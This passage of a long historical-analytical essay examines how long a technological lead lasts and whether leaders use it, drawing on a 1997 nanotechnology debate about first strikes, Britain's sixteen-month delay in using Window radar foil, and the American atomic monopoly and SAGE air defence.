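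The order of the steps is less certain. The Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies places carbon on silicon directly with a microscope, so its route does not begin with nylon-like materials. A developer might skip some of the steps on which Feynman expected the world to gain experience. Bostrom said the steps might differ greatly in military value even if they took equally long. Feynman and Bostrom agreed, however, that if a superintelligence could do a thousand genius-years of work in a short time, only the molecular tools would hold progress back, and all the steps together would take almost no time.

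### Whether a leader would use its advantage

A leader able to conquer its rivals might still choose not to. Feynman thought the world stays stable because subduing a smaller power usually costs more than it brings in. Nanotechnology would make conquest cheaper, but it would also reduce the gains, because everything else would become cheap too. Anyone who wanted natural resources could go to the asteroid belt. Bostrom replied that the winner would gain "half the universe" and remove an enemy that might later destroy it. A stronger nanopower could also easily repair its war damage.

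On 3 September Bostrom proposed, as a point of near consensus, that a nanopower able to eliminate its competitors or prevent their rise would gain more than it lost by doing so, ethics aside. Feynman wrote, "I utterly disagree". Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, argued that the claim holds only if the attacker can reliably predict the result. A failed first strike could leave a powerful opponent with more reason to wipe out the attacker, and nobody can be sure what defences an opponent has hidden or could improvise.

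McCluskey's point is strongest for untested weapons, and the first nanotechnological weapons would be untested in war. It is weaker when the leader has a large and visible advantage, or believes it has one.

Finney brought up the years after 1945, when the United States alone had the atomic bomb and did not use it against the Soviet Union. Bostrom noted that the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had both favoured a preventive strike, but he thought a future leading power might also hold back, even if its restraint would predictably end in catastrophe for everyone. He insisted that he was predicting what powers would do, without taking sides. The domination he had in mind could also stop well short of extermination. Everyone willing to cooperate could join the dominant power, which would dissolve the armed forces of the states that refused and keep those states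 from dangerous nanotechnology.

### Two men with guns

If Feynman is right, rivals will stay close together. Bostrom argued that this would still not bring peace, using an example he credited to Drexler. Two men pointing guns at each other's heads are equal in power, but their situation is unstable because each has a better chance of surviving if he fires first.

A calculation shows the difference between balance and stability. Let a be a side's chance of surviving if it strikes first, b its chance if the other side strikes first, and p the probability that the other side will strike. If neither strikes, both survive. The side's chance of surviving is therefore 1 − p(1 − b) if it waits and a if it strikes, so striking is safer when p is greater than (1 − a)/(1 − b).

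Suppose, with invented figures, that each side's chance of survival is 0.9 if it shoots first (a) and 0.1 if the other does (b), as with the two gunmen. Each side is then safer shooting if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will shoot. Each also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which raises its estimate of that chance (p). Now suppose that the victim can always hit back, so that a falls to 0.2. The threshold rises to 89 per cent, and both sides can safely wait even if they are quite suspicious. The two sides are equal in both cases, so the second is safer only because a first strike does not prevent the reply.

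F1 therefore must be combined with a second claim, F2, about first strikes. In the archive, Bostrom's sentence breaks off after "a first strike won't be". It presumably ended with something like "successful" or "worthwhile", since he had just explained that balance alone does not make either side safe.

### Gubrud's few years

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, was one of the few to estimate how long the lead would last. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), he wrote that the first country to develop advanced nanotechnology would have "at most a few years" in which to impose an order that prevented any competitor from rising. Otherwise, it would have to face a competitor.

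Gubrud expected that once assemblers seemed to be within reach of, say, a five-year effort, the United States, Japan and Europe would race to build them, with Russia, China, India, Israel and others joining in. He argued that finishing sooner would cost steeply more, so even a very large budget would buy a lead of only a few years. For the same reason, countries that could not afford a crash programme might not finish far behind. He expected the industry to grow up in several places at once, and thought it most likely that several powers would get the technology at about the same time.

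He also doubted that the leading side would use those few years to attack. Nuclear weapons would deter it until nanotechnology had become very refined, and even then politicians might not dare to attack. Democratic leaders would probably be unwilling to start an unprovoked war against a large country, even one that had lost its nuclear weapons. This part of his answer offers little reassurance if a dictatorship gets the technology first.

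Gubrud thought the equals who emerged from this race would be in more danger than the nuclear powers had been, because they could arm so quickly. If replicators copied themselves every fifteen minutes or so, a country could turn most of its available material into weapons in as little as a day. A rival's disadvantage would double with each generation it started late, reaching four to one after half an hour and sixteen to one after an hour. Gubrud thought that even a few-to-one advantage might assure the success of a first strike. The late starter would catch up once the other side ran short of material, so the leader would have only hours to use its advantage.

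Opposing forces that mingle in the oceans and in orbit would add to the pressure, because the more densely they were packed, the less time a weapon would need to reach its nearest target. An attacker that struck everywhere at once could do most of its damage before the victim's forces had passed on the alarm. Masses of tiny sensors would also find the missile submarines that have made nuclear retaliation dependable. In the calculation above, this raises a, the attacker's chance of surviving. Gubrud concluded that deterrence would eventually become obsolete. A nuclear power that had fallen behind could delay this by building more warheads, and he thought the larger ones could reach tens of thousands in a decade or so. A decade is longer than the lead he allowed, so such a country would have to begin before it had lost the race.

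Trade might also restrain the rivals less. Gubrud expected countries to make more of what they need from local materials. IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* warns that nanotechnology threatens both nuclear deterrence and the commercial ties that give countries a stake in one another.

### When the shield itself is the provocation

In September 1997 Yudkowsky expected governments with nanotechnological arsenals to fall back on mutual assured destruction, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. He thought they would see any proposed immune system as they had seen missile defences, as a threat to the balance, and that an attempt to set one up "would probably provoke a first strike".

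They would fear the situation in the third row of the table above, where the rival has a weapon that is about to become useless. If the rival suspects that the leader will attack once protected by the shield, its best moment to strike is just before the shield is finished. Gubrud saw the same problem with shelters. A nuclear power that dug them for its whole population would alarm its rivals, though replicating machines might finish the digging within days, leaving the rivals little time to react.

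A leader could escape most of this danger by finishing its shield before anyone else had nanotechnological weapons. Rivals might still strike with nuclear weapons, which is why defence against older arms matters so much in F1. If the shield is late, the exposed period is also dangerous because rivals can see the leader's progress and know they would have to act before the shield is finished.

### Building the shield together

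Rivals who fear a shield because one side will own it might fear it less if they all owned it. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose a shared active shield, with the aim of "mutually assured survival". Many parties would design it openly while people can still only simulate nanotechnology, and all would commit in advance to switching it on at the same time. The parts of the shield would monitor one another as well as the outside world, and would act against any part that broke the rules.

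Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* gives several reasons not to leave defence to one leader or a world government. Great power attracts people who want it for bad reasons, and good people who hold it become targets for extortion. If a single dominant body destroyed itself, it might take civilisation with it. States that expected such a body to emerge might also attack first to avoid coming under its control. The authors admit a "great fear" that an active shield would be a permanent military takeover. Any state able to deploy a shield with safeguards could also deploy one without them. The paper cites ThinThread, a surveillance programme at the American National Security Agency that kept people's data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency dropped it for a system without those protections.

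Members of the 1997 list had already suggested parts of this plan. Feynman imagined several overlapping immune systems, and Bostrom reworded his own condition so that "one immune system or another" would have to protect the whole Earth. Another member argued that people making their own nanotechnology would themselves be the immune system. Yudkowsky thought stability depended heavily on the number of nanopowers. Three or four might be about as stable as the nuclear powers, allowing for the chance of a successful first strike, but more than a hundred would be like everyone having a nuclear arsenal.

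Simultaneous deployment would remove the dangerous moment when only one side has a shield, but the leader would have to wait for the others and so give up its lead. The plan also needs parties of roughly similar strength. If one of ten equal members turned on the rest, the other nine could resist it, but they could do little against a member that held most of the power. The Foresight authors acknowledge that the United States and China would have to give up considerable military power, and do not know how to persuade them to do so.

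Peterson and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will successfully use the design-ahead period for safety, because one side may be able to deploy before the others and decide to attack. Finished designs make this worse, since every party knows how quickly the others could move once the tools exist. They write that they "see no simple answer to this challenge".

### Holding others back

Drexler, by contrast, thought the leader may have to stop others from catching up. A leader that can do so can make its lead last as long as it needs to build its shield. In the first days of the 1997 thread, Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky that nanotechnology should be confined to a single group if a first strike was likely enough to succeed, and added that the group could be democratic.

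*Policy and Prospects* describes a milder version in which the industrial democracies hold the decisive lead jointly. They share research and trade freely among themselves, and strengthen controls that keep critical technologies from the remaining dictatorships. Working together lets them inspect one another almost automatically. In the chapter's less happy scenario, Japan, Europe and the United States race each other. Military planners find many ways for the leader to make a safe pre-emptive move, while defences "seem possible in principle, but not in time".

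The same chapter gives good reasons to doubt that controls could hold for long. A second country had nuclear weapons 49 months after the first, although each bomb needed large quantities of exotic material. Nanotechnology would grow out of ordinary chemistry, which thousands of people practise around the world, some of them in illegal drug laboratories. By the 1980s, somebody had built a scanning tunnelling microscope, the kind of instrument that can move single atoms, for an American high school science fair. Export controls could delay a dictatorship that wanted to buy finished machines, but would do much less to stop its own chemists from developing them.

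A leader could hold those chemists back for long only through inspections that their government accepted or through force, and threatening force could provoke the attack the leader was trying to prevent. A coalition of most of the technologically strong countries would have fewer such rivals to restrain than a single state would. It therefore has a better chance of keeping its lead until it has built a shield, provided that its members do not start racing one another.

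## Radar-jamming foil in the Second World War

In 1942 the British government held back a new means of attack because its own defences could not yet cope if Germany copied it. This was roughly what Drexler hoped his "leading force" would do. Bombers could drop "Window", bundles of metallised paper strips, to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. Britain kept it out of use for about sixteen months while German fighters and guns, many of them directed by radar, shot down its bombers. Germany had the same device, called Düppel, and was hiding it for the same reason.

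### How the strips worked

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes. A metal strip half as long as the radar's wavelength resonates with the incoming wave, so the wave drives a strong current along the strip, and this current radiates a strong echo. For its size, the strip gives a much stronger echo than an aeroplane.

The Würzburg, the German radar that aimed searchlights and anti-aircraft guns, worked at around 500 megahertz, a wavelength of 60 centimetres. The foil strips, codenamed Window, therefore had to be about 30 centimetres long. Jack Furner, a bomber navigator in 1943, gives that length in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). About 2,000 strips looked like one heavy bomber on radar. Furner also cites a calculation by the historian Alfred Price that some 700 bombers dropping Window would have looked like 11,000.

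Foil strips have two weaknesses. They lose their forward speed almost at once and then drift with the wind, so a radar operator can in principle pick out the echoes that still move as fast as a bomber. Winston Churchill, the wartime prime minister, thought this would be very difficult in the few minutes available (*The Hinge of Fate*, 1950). Strips cut for one wavelength are also much less effective against a radar that uses another.

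### Sixteen months of waiting

Churchill writes that the physicist Frederick Lindemann prompted him to put the idea to a government committee on air defence in 1937. The experts were doubtful, and nobody tested it until early 1942, when Dr Jackson, a spectroscopist who had become a night-fighter pilot, ran successful trials. In April the Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, agreed that Bomber Command could use it.

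Then Lindemann, by now Lord Cherwell, pointed out that the strips would blind night fighters' radar as well as the radar that aimed guns. British night fighters depended on their radar, so the Chiefs withdrew their permission. The British official history, Webster and Frankland's *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (1961), calls the decision surprising, because the German bomber force was already much weaker than the British one and shrinking.

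The secret of Window was poorly kept from the start. It had come so close to being used that people throughout the air force gossiped about it, and it soon inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials decided to spread a rumour that the trials had failed. In October 1942 a scientific intelligence report called it "certain" that the Germans fully understood the principle.

Sir Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser, thought this meant there was no secret left to keep, so Bomber Command should start using the foil at once. His argument overlooked the possibility that the Germans knew about the foil but would not use it until Britain did. In that case, waiting could still protect British cities by giving the Germans no reason to start using it themselves.

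Tizard was absent when the air force's leaders met on 4 November. The head of Fighter Command was still worried about his night fighters, and Bomber Command's representative did not press for Window, saying that sending three hundred or more bombers an hour over a target was already disrupting the defences. The leaders put Window off again. Furner says that Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, never wavered in wanting it, but Webster and Frankland, who worked from the minutes and letters, found that he did little to get it at this stage.

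By March 1943 the Air Staff had estimated that Window would save 35 per cent of the bombers then being shot down. It attributed 70 per cent of the bombers lost to enemy action to night fighters, about half of them guided by radar, and the other 30 per cent to guns, two-thirds of them aimed by radar. Webster and Frankland object that the estimate assumed radar-guided fighters and guns would achieve nothing against Window. But on that assumption the saving would be 55 per cent, because the radar-guided fighters' share alone is 35 per cent and the guns' share adds another 20.

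A conference on 2 April recommended using Window from 1 May. Attendees also learned that factories were making too little Window and making it the wrong size, and that an automatic launcher was another eighteen months away. The Chiefs of Staff then postponed using Window until after the invasion of Sicily, because German bombers might have used foil against the landings.

The last argument took place on 15 July. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, still feared for British cities. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, replied that the German bomber force was "weak, badly trained and fully extended". Churchill took responsibility for the decision, and Bomber Command got permission to begin on 23 July. (Churchill's own account has the decisive meeting on 22 June.)

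### Hamburg and the German recovery

On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg carrying Window, and 12 did not return. Searchlights swept the sky aimlessly, and British listeners heard German controllers and pilots quarrelling over the radio.

The effect on losses soon weakened. Most figures in the table come from Webster and Frankland. The losses on the later Hamburg raids and the figures for Peenemünde and Berlin come from the Royal Air Force Historical Society. The figures for 30 March come from Cummings's *People, ideas, machines VII*, a set of notes on the memoir of R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Staff.

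| Raids | Bombers sent | Lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major raids, March to July 1943, before Window | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, 24 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29 July | 700 to 800 | 27 | 3.4 to 3.9% |
| Peenemünde, 17 August | about 600 | 40 | 6.7% |
| All major raids on Germany, 24 July to 18 November | 17,021 | 695 | 4.1% |
| Battle of Berlin, November 1943 to March 1944 | about 10,000 | about 600 | 6% |
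| Night of 30 March 1944 | 795 | 96 | 12% |

In the table, the loss rate over the first four months of using foil was only about 13 per cent lower than before, and by the winter it was higher. These figures do not support either part of Churchill's recollection that losses fell to nearly half for some months and never returned to their old level.

This comparison probably understates Window's effect. Webster and Frankland had every reason to think losses would otherwise have risen, because German night fighters were improving and the bombers were flying deeper into Germany. They also note that many of the new targets had fewer guns than the Ruhr, which would tend to lower losses. The share of bombers that returned damaged, mostly by guns, fell from 11.5 to 6.6 per cent, and they attribute part of this fall to Window.

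At first, the Germans recovered by changing how they used their existing aircraft. Before Hamburg, ground controllers had tracked bombers by radar and steered fighters towards them one at a time. Now they sent fighters where the foil was thickest, since the bombers had to be nearby, and left the pilots to find targets by the light of searchlights and fires. Radar operators learned to tell real echoes from false ones by their speed, and engineers built attachments for the Würzburg radar to help them. A new airborne radar, the SN-2, used a different waveband from the sets that Window had jammed. According to Cummings, the SN-2 and the bombers' careless use of their own radio and radar let German fighters inflict heavy losses for months, up to the disaster of 30 March.

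Jones nevertheless judged in October 1943 that Window was working even better than anyone could have hoped. His judgement may be consistent with the loss figures, because the guns and searchlights still depended on radar that the foil could confuse, while many of the fighters no longer did.

### Düppel, and the foil that fell on Britain

German engineers had tested foil in about 1942 on an estate called Düppel, which gave the device its German name. Churchill writes that Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, saw the danger to his own defences, impounded all the papers and strictly forbade anyone to mention it. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* likewise attributes the German restraint to fear of giving the British a way to counter German radar. Neither Göring's order nor the rumour about failed trials kept the idea from the other side. However, the order may have kept it from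 German engineers who could have prepared a counter before the Hamburg raids.

The Japanese navy developed its own version of Window, called "deceiving paper", and used it over the Solomon Islands in mid-1943. British officers had worried that an enemy could copy Window because it was so simple, but its simplicity also made it easy for an enemy to invent independently.

German bombers dropped foil on the night of 7 October 1943, eleven weeks after the British raid on Hamburg, and again in the raids on London early the next year. Their 80-centimetre strips suited the older British night-fighter radar, AI Mark IV, which worked at 190 to 195 megahertz, so the ideal strip was 77 to 79 centimetres long. Martin Streetly, a historian of electronic warfare, describes this radar in *Journal 28* as very susceptible to Window. A British squadron was still flying with it over Germany in the summer of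 1943.

Britain's defence against German foil was a newer airborne radar with a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, which could distinguish targets more finely and for which the German strips were the wrong length. Such sets existed by 1942, and Furner says that Fighter Command stopped objecting to Window once it had evidence that a newly revised set could tell aircraft from foil. But Britain went ahead with Window while this defence was only partly in place. Churchill writes that the June conference gave the highest priority to developing, producing and installing countermeasures, with Jackson again taking a leading part.

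German use of foil made little difference over Britain. The Germans had few bombers left, and the many British night fighters often found them despite the foil. Webster and Frankland say that the Germans made little effective use of it in the Mediterranean either, but there was at least one serious exception. On 2 December 1943 German bombers used foil to deceive Allied radar when they attacked Bari, in Italy.

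Cummings reports from Jones's memoir that Göring assumed the British must have worked out a countermeasure to Window because they were using it openly, though they had not finished one.

### Whether the wait was worth it

Between 1 April and 14 July 1943 Britain lost 858 bombers and Germany lost 27. The Chiefs of Staff thought that Window could have saved 286 of the British bombers, a third of the total. Portal, using a lower count of 682 losses, put the saving at 230. At seven men to a heavy bomber, these estimates represent between 1,600 and 2,000 airmen, some of whom will have survived as prisoners. At a loss rate of 4.7 per cent, a crew had about a 24 per cent chance of completing a tour of thirty operations. With a third fewer losses, the chance would have been 38 per cent.

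Both estimates are probably too high, because they assume that the saving would have lasted for three and a half months, but the Germans began to adapt within days. Applying the 13 per cent fall that followed Hamburg to the 858 losses instead gives a saving of about 115 bombers, or some 800 men. This estimate is probably too low, for the reasons Webster and Frankland give. None of these estimates covers the first year of the delay.

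The surprise could also work only once. Bomber Command had an average of just over 500 aircraft ready with crews at the beginning of 1943, and it later sent 791 to Hamburg. Using Window in 1942 would have protected a smaller force and given the Germans a year to adapt before the large raids began. This is a good reason to time Window's first use carefully, but it is unrelated to waiting for a defence.

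By 1943 there was little danger from German bombers using the foil against Britain. In the spring the Air Ministry estimated that Germany could send 20 to 25 long-range bombers against England in a steady campaign, and in June it cut the figure to between 10 and 15. Churchill still thought that Britain had released Window "at about the right time", because nobody could be certain of German strength and renewed raids against a weakened defence would have been very discouraging. Webster and Frankland thought that Germany's feeble bomber force had, by bluff, delayed Britain's use of Window for sixteen months.

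They seem to be right about most of the delay. In the spring of 1942 the new British radar was only beginning to arrive, and a few months' caution was reasonable. The attack on Bari makes the postponement for Sicily look sensible too, since foil could have helped German bombers against crowded ships. The delay from November 1942 to April 1943 is the hardest to defend. The government had been told that the Germans understood the principle, yet it neither used Window nor had enough of it made in the right size.

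All these estimates count only British aircraft and crews. Window helped the bombers reach Hamburg, where the raids killed more than 40,000 civilians. Bomber Command would probably have attacked the city without it, but counting German lives as well leaves much less reason to regret the delay.

Neither Britain nor Germany had much of a lead. Both tested foil in about 1942, and each was vulnerable to the other's for more than a year. Neither used it in that time because each feared what would happen to its own radar if it went first, and Germany had few bombers to exploit it. British officials at first believed they were guarding a lead, much as an AI company might withhold a model without knowing whether a rival already has an equal one. After October 1942 they had good evidence that they had no lead. They could have used the time to build a defence, but in June 1943, fourteen months after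 the Chiefs of Staff first approved Window (the British foil), that work still needed the highest priority.

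## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States had a clear lead with the atomic bomb, whereas Britain and Germany had tested radar-jamming foil at about the same time. It exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union exploded its first on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later. American leaders used those years to build more bombs and to propose international control of atomic energy. They did very little about defence against bombers until the monopoly was nearly over.

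### How long people expected it to last

Estimates of how long the monopoly would last ranged from two years to forever, according to the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. One of the earliest and best came from Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the bomb project for President Roosevelt. They approached the Secretary of War in September 1944, reasoning that a free country could not keep the secret long, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In a memorandum that month, they wrote that any country with good scientists and engineers could reach the current American position in three or four years. The Americans still needed ten more months to test a bomb, so the forecast, taken literally, implied a Soviet bomb between mid-1948 and mid-1949.

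| Forecaster | When | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 1948 to 1949 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves again | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | 1946 | 1949 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
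| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, gave his estimate of three years in a book that Time's *Science* reviewed. The CIA's dates come from Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. According to a history published by the CIA, the agency was still giving those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

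Groves knew more about the project than anyone, but his forecasts were among the worst. He thought the physics was fairly easy and the industrial work hard. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, reports that he asked American industrialists about Soviet capacity in May 1945, and they told him the Soviet Union lacked the factories. Unlike most other forecasters, he also knew the secret that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, which did slow the Soviet project, but failed to allow for what Stalin would do to overcome them.

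Stalin made the bomb a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that by 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people. About half of them were mining or looking for uranium. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, had promised a bomb for 1947. The first test came in 1949, two years later than he had promised but four years earlier than the CIA had expected.

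Gordin also points out that forecasters rarely said what they were forecasting. "Five years" could refer to a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. People who gave that estimate in 1945 were often still giving it in 1948, which moved the predicted date from 1950 to 1953.

The United States nearly failed to detect the first Soviet atomic test, which ended its monopoly. The Soviet government did not announce the test because it feared an attack before it had a stockpile. On 3 September, an American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion. The aircraft was part of a monitoring network that, according to the National Security Archive, had begun to operate routinely only that spring.

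### Spies, a published report and German ore

Soviet agents had told Moscow about the British and American work by the autumn of 1941. The most valuable of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, later sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from the laboratory at Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history, estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. On those figures, the American lead would have lasted between five and five and a half years without the spying.

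The American government itself gave away some information when it published the Smyth Report, days after the bombing of Nagasaki. This official account of the project revealed which ways of making bomb material had worked. Soviet translators read it closely enough to keep a sentence, cut from a later American edition, about fission by-products that had nearly stopped the American reactors from working. It is hard to say how many months the report saved, because spies had supplied much of the same information. But anyone on the Soviet project could read the report, while Kurchatov had to hide the stolen papers from most of his scientists.

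Besides information, the Soviet project lacked uranium, and in August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get enough. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that uranium captured in Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. If that year can be added to the 18 months saved by spying, which is doubtful, the American lead could have lasted until early 1952 without either.

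The lead in hydrogen bombs, which get much of their energy from fusing light atoms, was shorter. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes the CIA's historians, who counted nine months from the first American test in November 1952 to the first Soviet thermonuclear weapon in August 1953. But the American device was far more powerful, though much too big for a bomber to carry, and the Soviet weapon was smaller and more limited in design. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb of the more powerful kind until November 1955, so by that measure the lead was three years.

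### "There Is No Defense"

Some of the scientists who built the bomb had warned that there would be no good defence against it. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report said that science had often provided protection against the weapons it made possible, but could not promise this for nuclear weapons, and that only the political organisation of the world could provide it. The committee expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years, and to draw level in eight or ten if the Americans kept working hard.

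*One World or None*, a best-selling collection of essays from 1946, took the same view. Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had worked on radar during the war, called his chapter "There Is No Defense". He meant that shooting down most of the bombers might not be enough. In the Second World War, an air defence that destroyed a tenth of the attackers on every raid could wear down a bomber force within weeks. Against atomic bombs, a defence that destroyed nine-tenths of the attackers on the first raid might still lose several cities.

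If there was no defence to build, the sensible use of the lead was to negotiate. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. The authority would spread the plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would still need time to make bombs, so other countries would have warning. The plan would in effect have replaced the American lead with a shorter one that nobody could use in secret.

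Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishment for violators that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones before discussing inspection. The great powers would also keep their veto. A United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

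Each side asked the other to make the first concession. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and stop its project while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The timing was also poor. Holloway found no substantive discussion of the bomb between Washington and Moscow from Hiroshima until the talks opened. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in front of Soviet observers.

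A better offer would probably have failed too. Holloway says the Soviet Union's two priorities were to build a bomb as soon as possible and to deny the Americans any diplomatic advantage from theirs. He began his research sympathetic to the physicist Niels Bohr, who had wanted to approach Stalin before the bomb was used, but came to doubt that Stalin would have given up his own bomb.

### A small stockpile

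The arsenal grew slowly at first. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the numbers.

| Year | American bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

The United States had very few atomic bombs during the first half of its monopoly. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. In September 1945 the air force had asked for at least 123 bombs and preferably 466. It got the smaller number in 1949 and the larger one in 1952.

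### The arguments for attacking first

Early in 1946, Groves wrote that, "if we were ruthlessly realistic", the United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In the 1997 debate on nanotechnology, Bostrom mentioned Bertrand Russell as one of two advocates of a preventive strike. Russell wanted the West to threaten war first, to make the Soviet Union accept international control.

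The argument for preventive war was that if war with the Soviet Union was likely sooner or later, it would be far less terrible while only the United States had atomic bombs, and each year of waiting reduced that advantage. Anyone who thought a nuclear-armed Stalin would eventually attack could claim that attacking first would save lives.

The strongest practical objection to an atomic attack on the Soviet Union was that it would not have worked. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the country surrender. Soviet armies could still overrun much of western Europe. A year earlier the United States had fewer than half the bombs the plan required.

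A smaller strike on the Soviet atomic plants would have needed good intelligence, and Gordin writes that the Americans had no agents in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government also tried to make them doubt that they still had a monopoly. In November 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declared that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Even a successful strike would only have delayed the Soviet programme, unless the United States was prepared to occupy the country or bomb it again whenever rebuilding began.

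Many officials also found preventive war repugnant. NSC-68, a review of American strategy from April 1950, rejected it partly because Americans would not accept an unprovoked attack and partly for the Harmon committee's reasons. That September the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a newspaper he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week. President Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

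The long forecasts probably helped to keep the peace by letting leaders put off a decision about whether to strike that a known deadline might have forced. A government that had planned to strike just before the CIA's "most probable" date for the first Soviet bomb would have been almost four years late.

### Air defence before and after the Soviet test

When the Air Defense Command opened in March 1946, it had two fighter squadrons and a few radars to defend the whole country. NORAD's *Nineteen Years of Air Defense* (1965), an official history by the joint American and Canadian command, says that the United States felt secure behind its atomic monopoly and its long-range bombers. It adds, fairly, that there was no great threat yet. The Soviet Union did not yet have an atomic bomb, but by January 1949 American intelligence credited it with 250 bombers that could deliver one, Tu-4s about as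 good as the American B-29.

The air force put up a temporary network of wartime radars in 1948. In March 1949 Congress approved a permanent one, with 75 stations in the United States and ten in Alaska. Even after the Soviet test, the air force closed its Air Defense Command, which by then existed only on paper, in July 1950. It reopened the command six months later, after the Korean War had begun.

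George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, visited a radar station after the Soviet test and was appalled. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history of the project, he wrote to the air force in November 1949 and by January was leading a committee that met weekly. The committee worked out that a bomber could cross the Arctic at high altitude and drop beneath the radar beams for only the last tenth of its journey. Because a radar cannot detect aircraft below its horizon, the defenders would need many radars close together and a machine that could combine their reports quickly enough to direct fighters.

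No suitable computer was on the market, and manufacturers dismissed Valley as a crackpot. He found one, Whirlwind, on his own campus. It had begun as part of a flight simulator for the navy, which was about to stop funding it. In September 1950 a radar sent its signals to Whirlwind over a telephone line, and a passing aircraft appeared on the computer's screen.

Ridenour, by then the air force's chief scientist, proposed a laboratory to develop the idea. Four years after writing "There Is No Defense", he estimated that the laboratory would need about 100 people and $2 million a year, but it grew to 1,800 people and more than $20 million. A study called Project Charles endorsed the plan in 1951. The result was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, in which computers turned radar reports into a picture of the sky and guided fighters and missiles towards intruders.

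A small version on Cape Cod was working by September 1953. The first full sector, covering New York, opened on 26 June 1958, and the system was complete in 1963, with 24 centres and hundreds of radars. It cost more than the Manhattan Project. By Ord's figures, the United States had spent about $1.8 billion on that project in its last three years. A separate chain of radars across the Arctic, the Distant Early Warning Line, came into use in 1957. Its planners had hoped it would give three to six hours' notice of a bomber attack.

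### How many bombers SAGE would have stopped

SAGE never faced an attack, so nobody found out whether it would have worked in war. In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, told the public to expect about 70 per cent of enemy bombers to get through even a much larger defence. The scientists were more hopeful. In the first series of live tests on Cape Cod, from November 1955 to January 1956, 50 bombers flew against Boston and 24 of the 62 fighters sent up made successful interceptions, stopping at most 48 per cent of the bombers. By 1957 the rate was close to 100 per cent, as long as the number of attackers did not exceed the number of interceptions the system could direct at once.

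A real attacker would have tried to exceed that number and would also have jammed the radars. According to NORAD's own history, the sets installed in the early 1950s were highly vulnerable to jamming. A successful interception in a test also did not show that the interceptor could have shot the bomber down.

The bombs had meanwhile become much more powerful. The average yield of weapons in the American stockpile rose from about 25 kilotons in 1949 to 1,100 kilotons in 1960. The area destroyed by blast grows roughly as the two-thirds power of yield, so the average weapon of 1960 could devastate about 13 times as much ground. If Soviet bombs grew at the same rate, a defence that stopped half the bombers in 1949 would have had to stop 96 per cent of them in 1960 to limit the damage to the same area.

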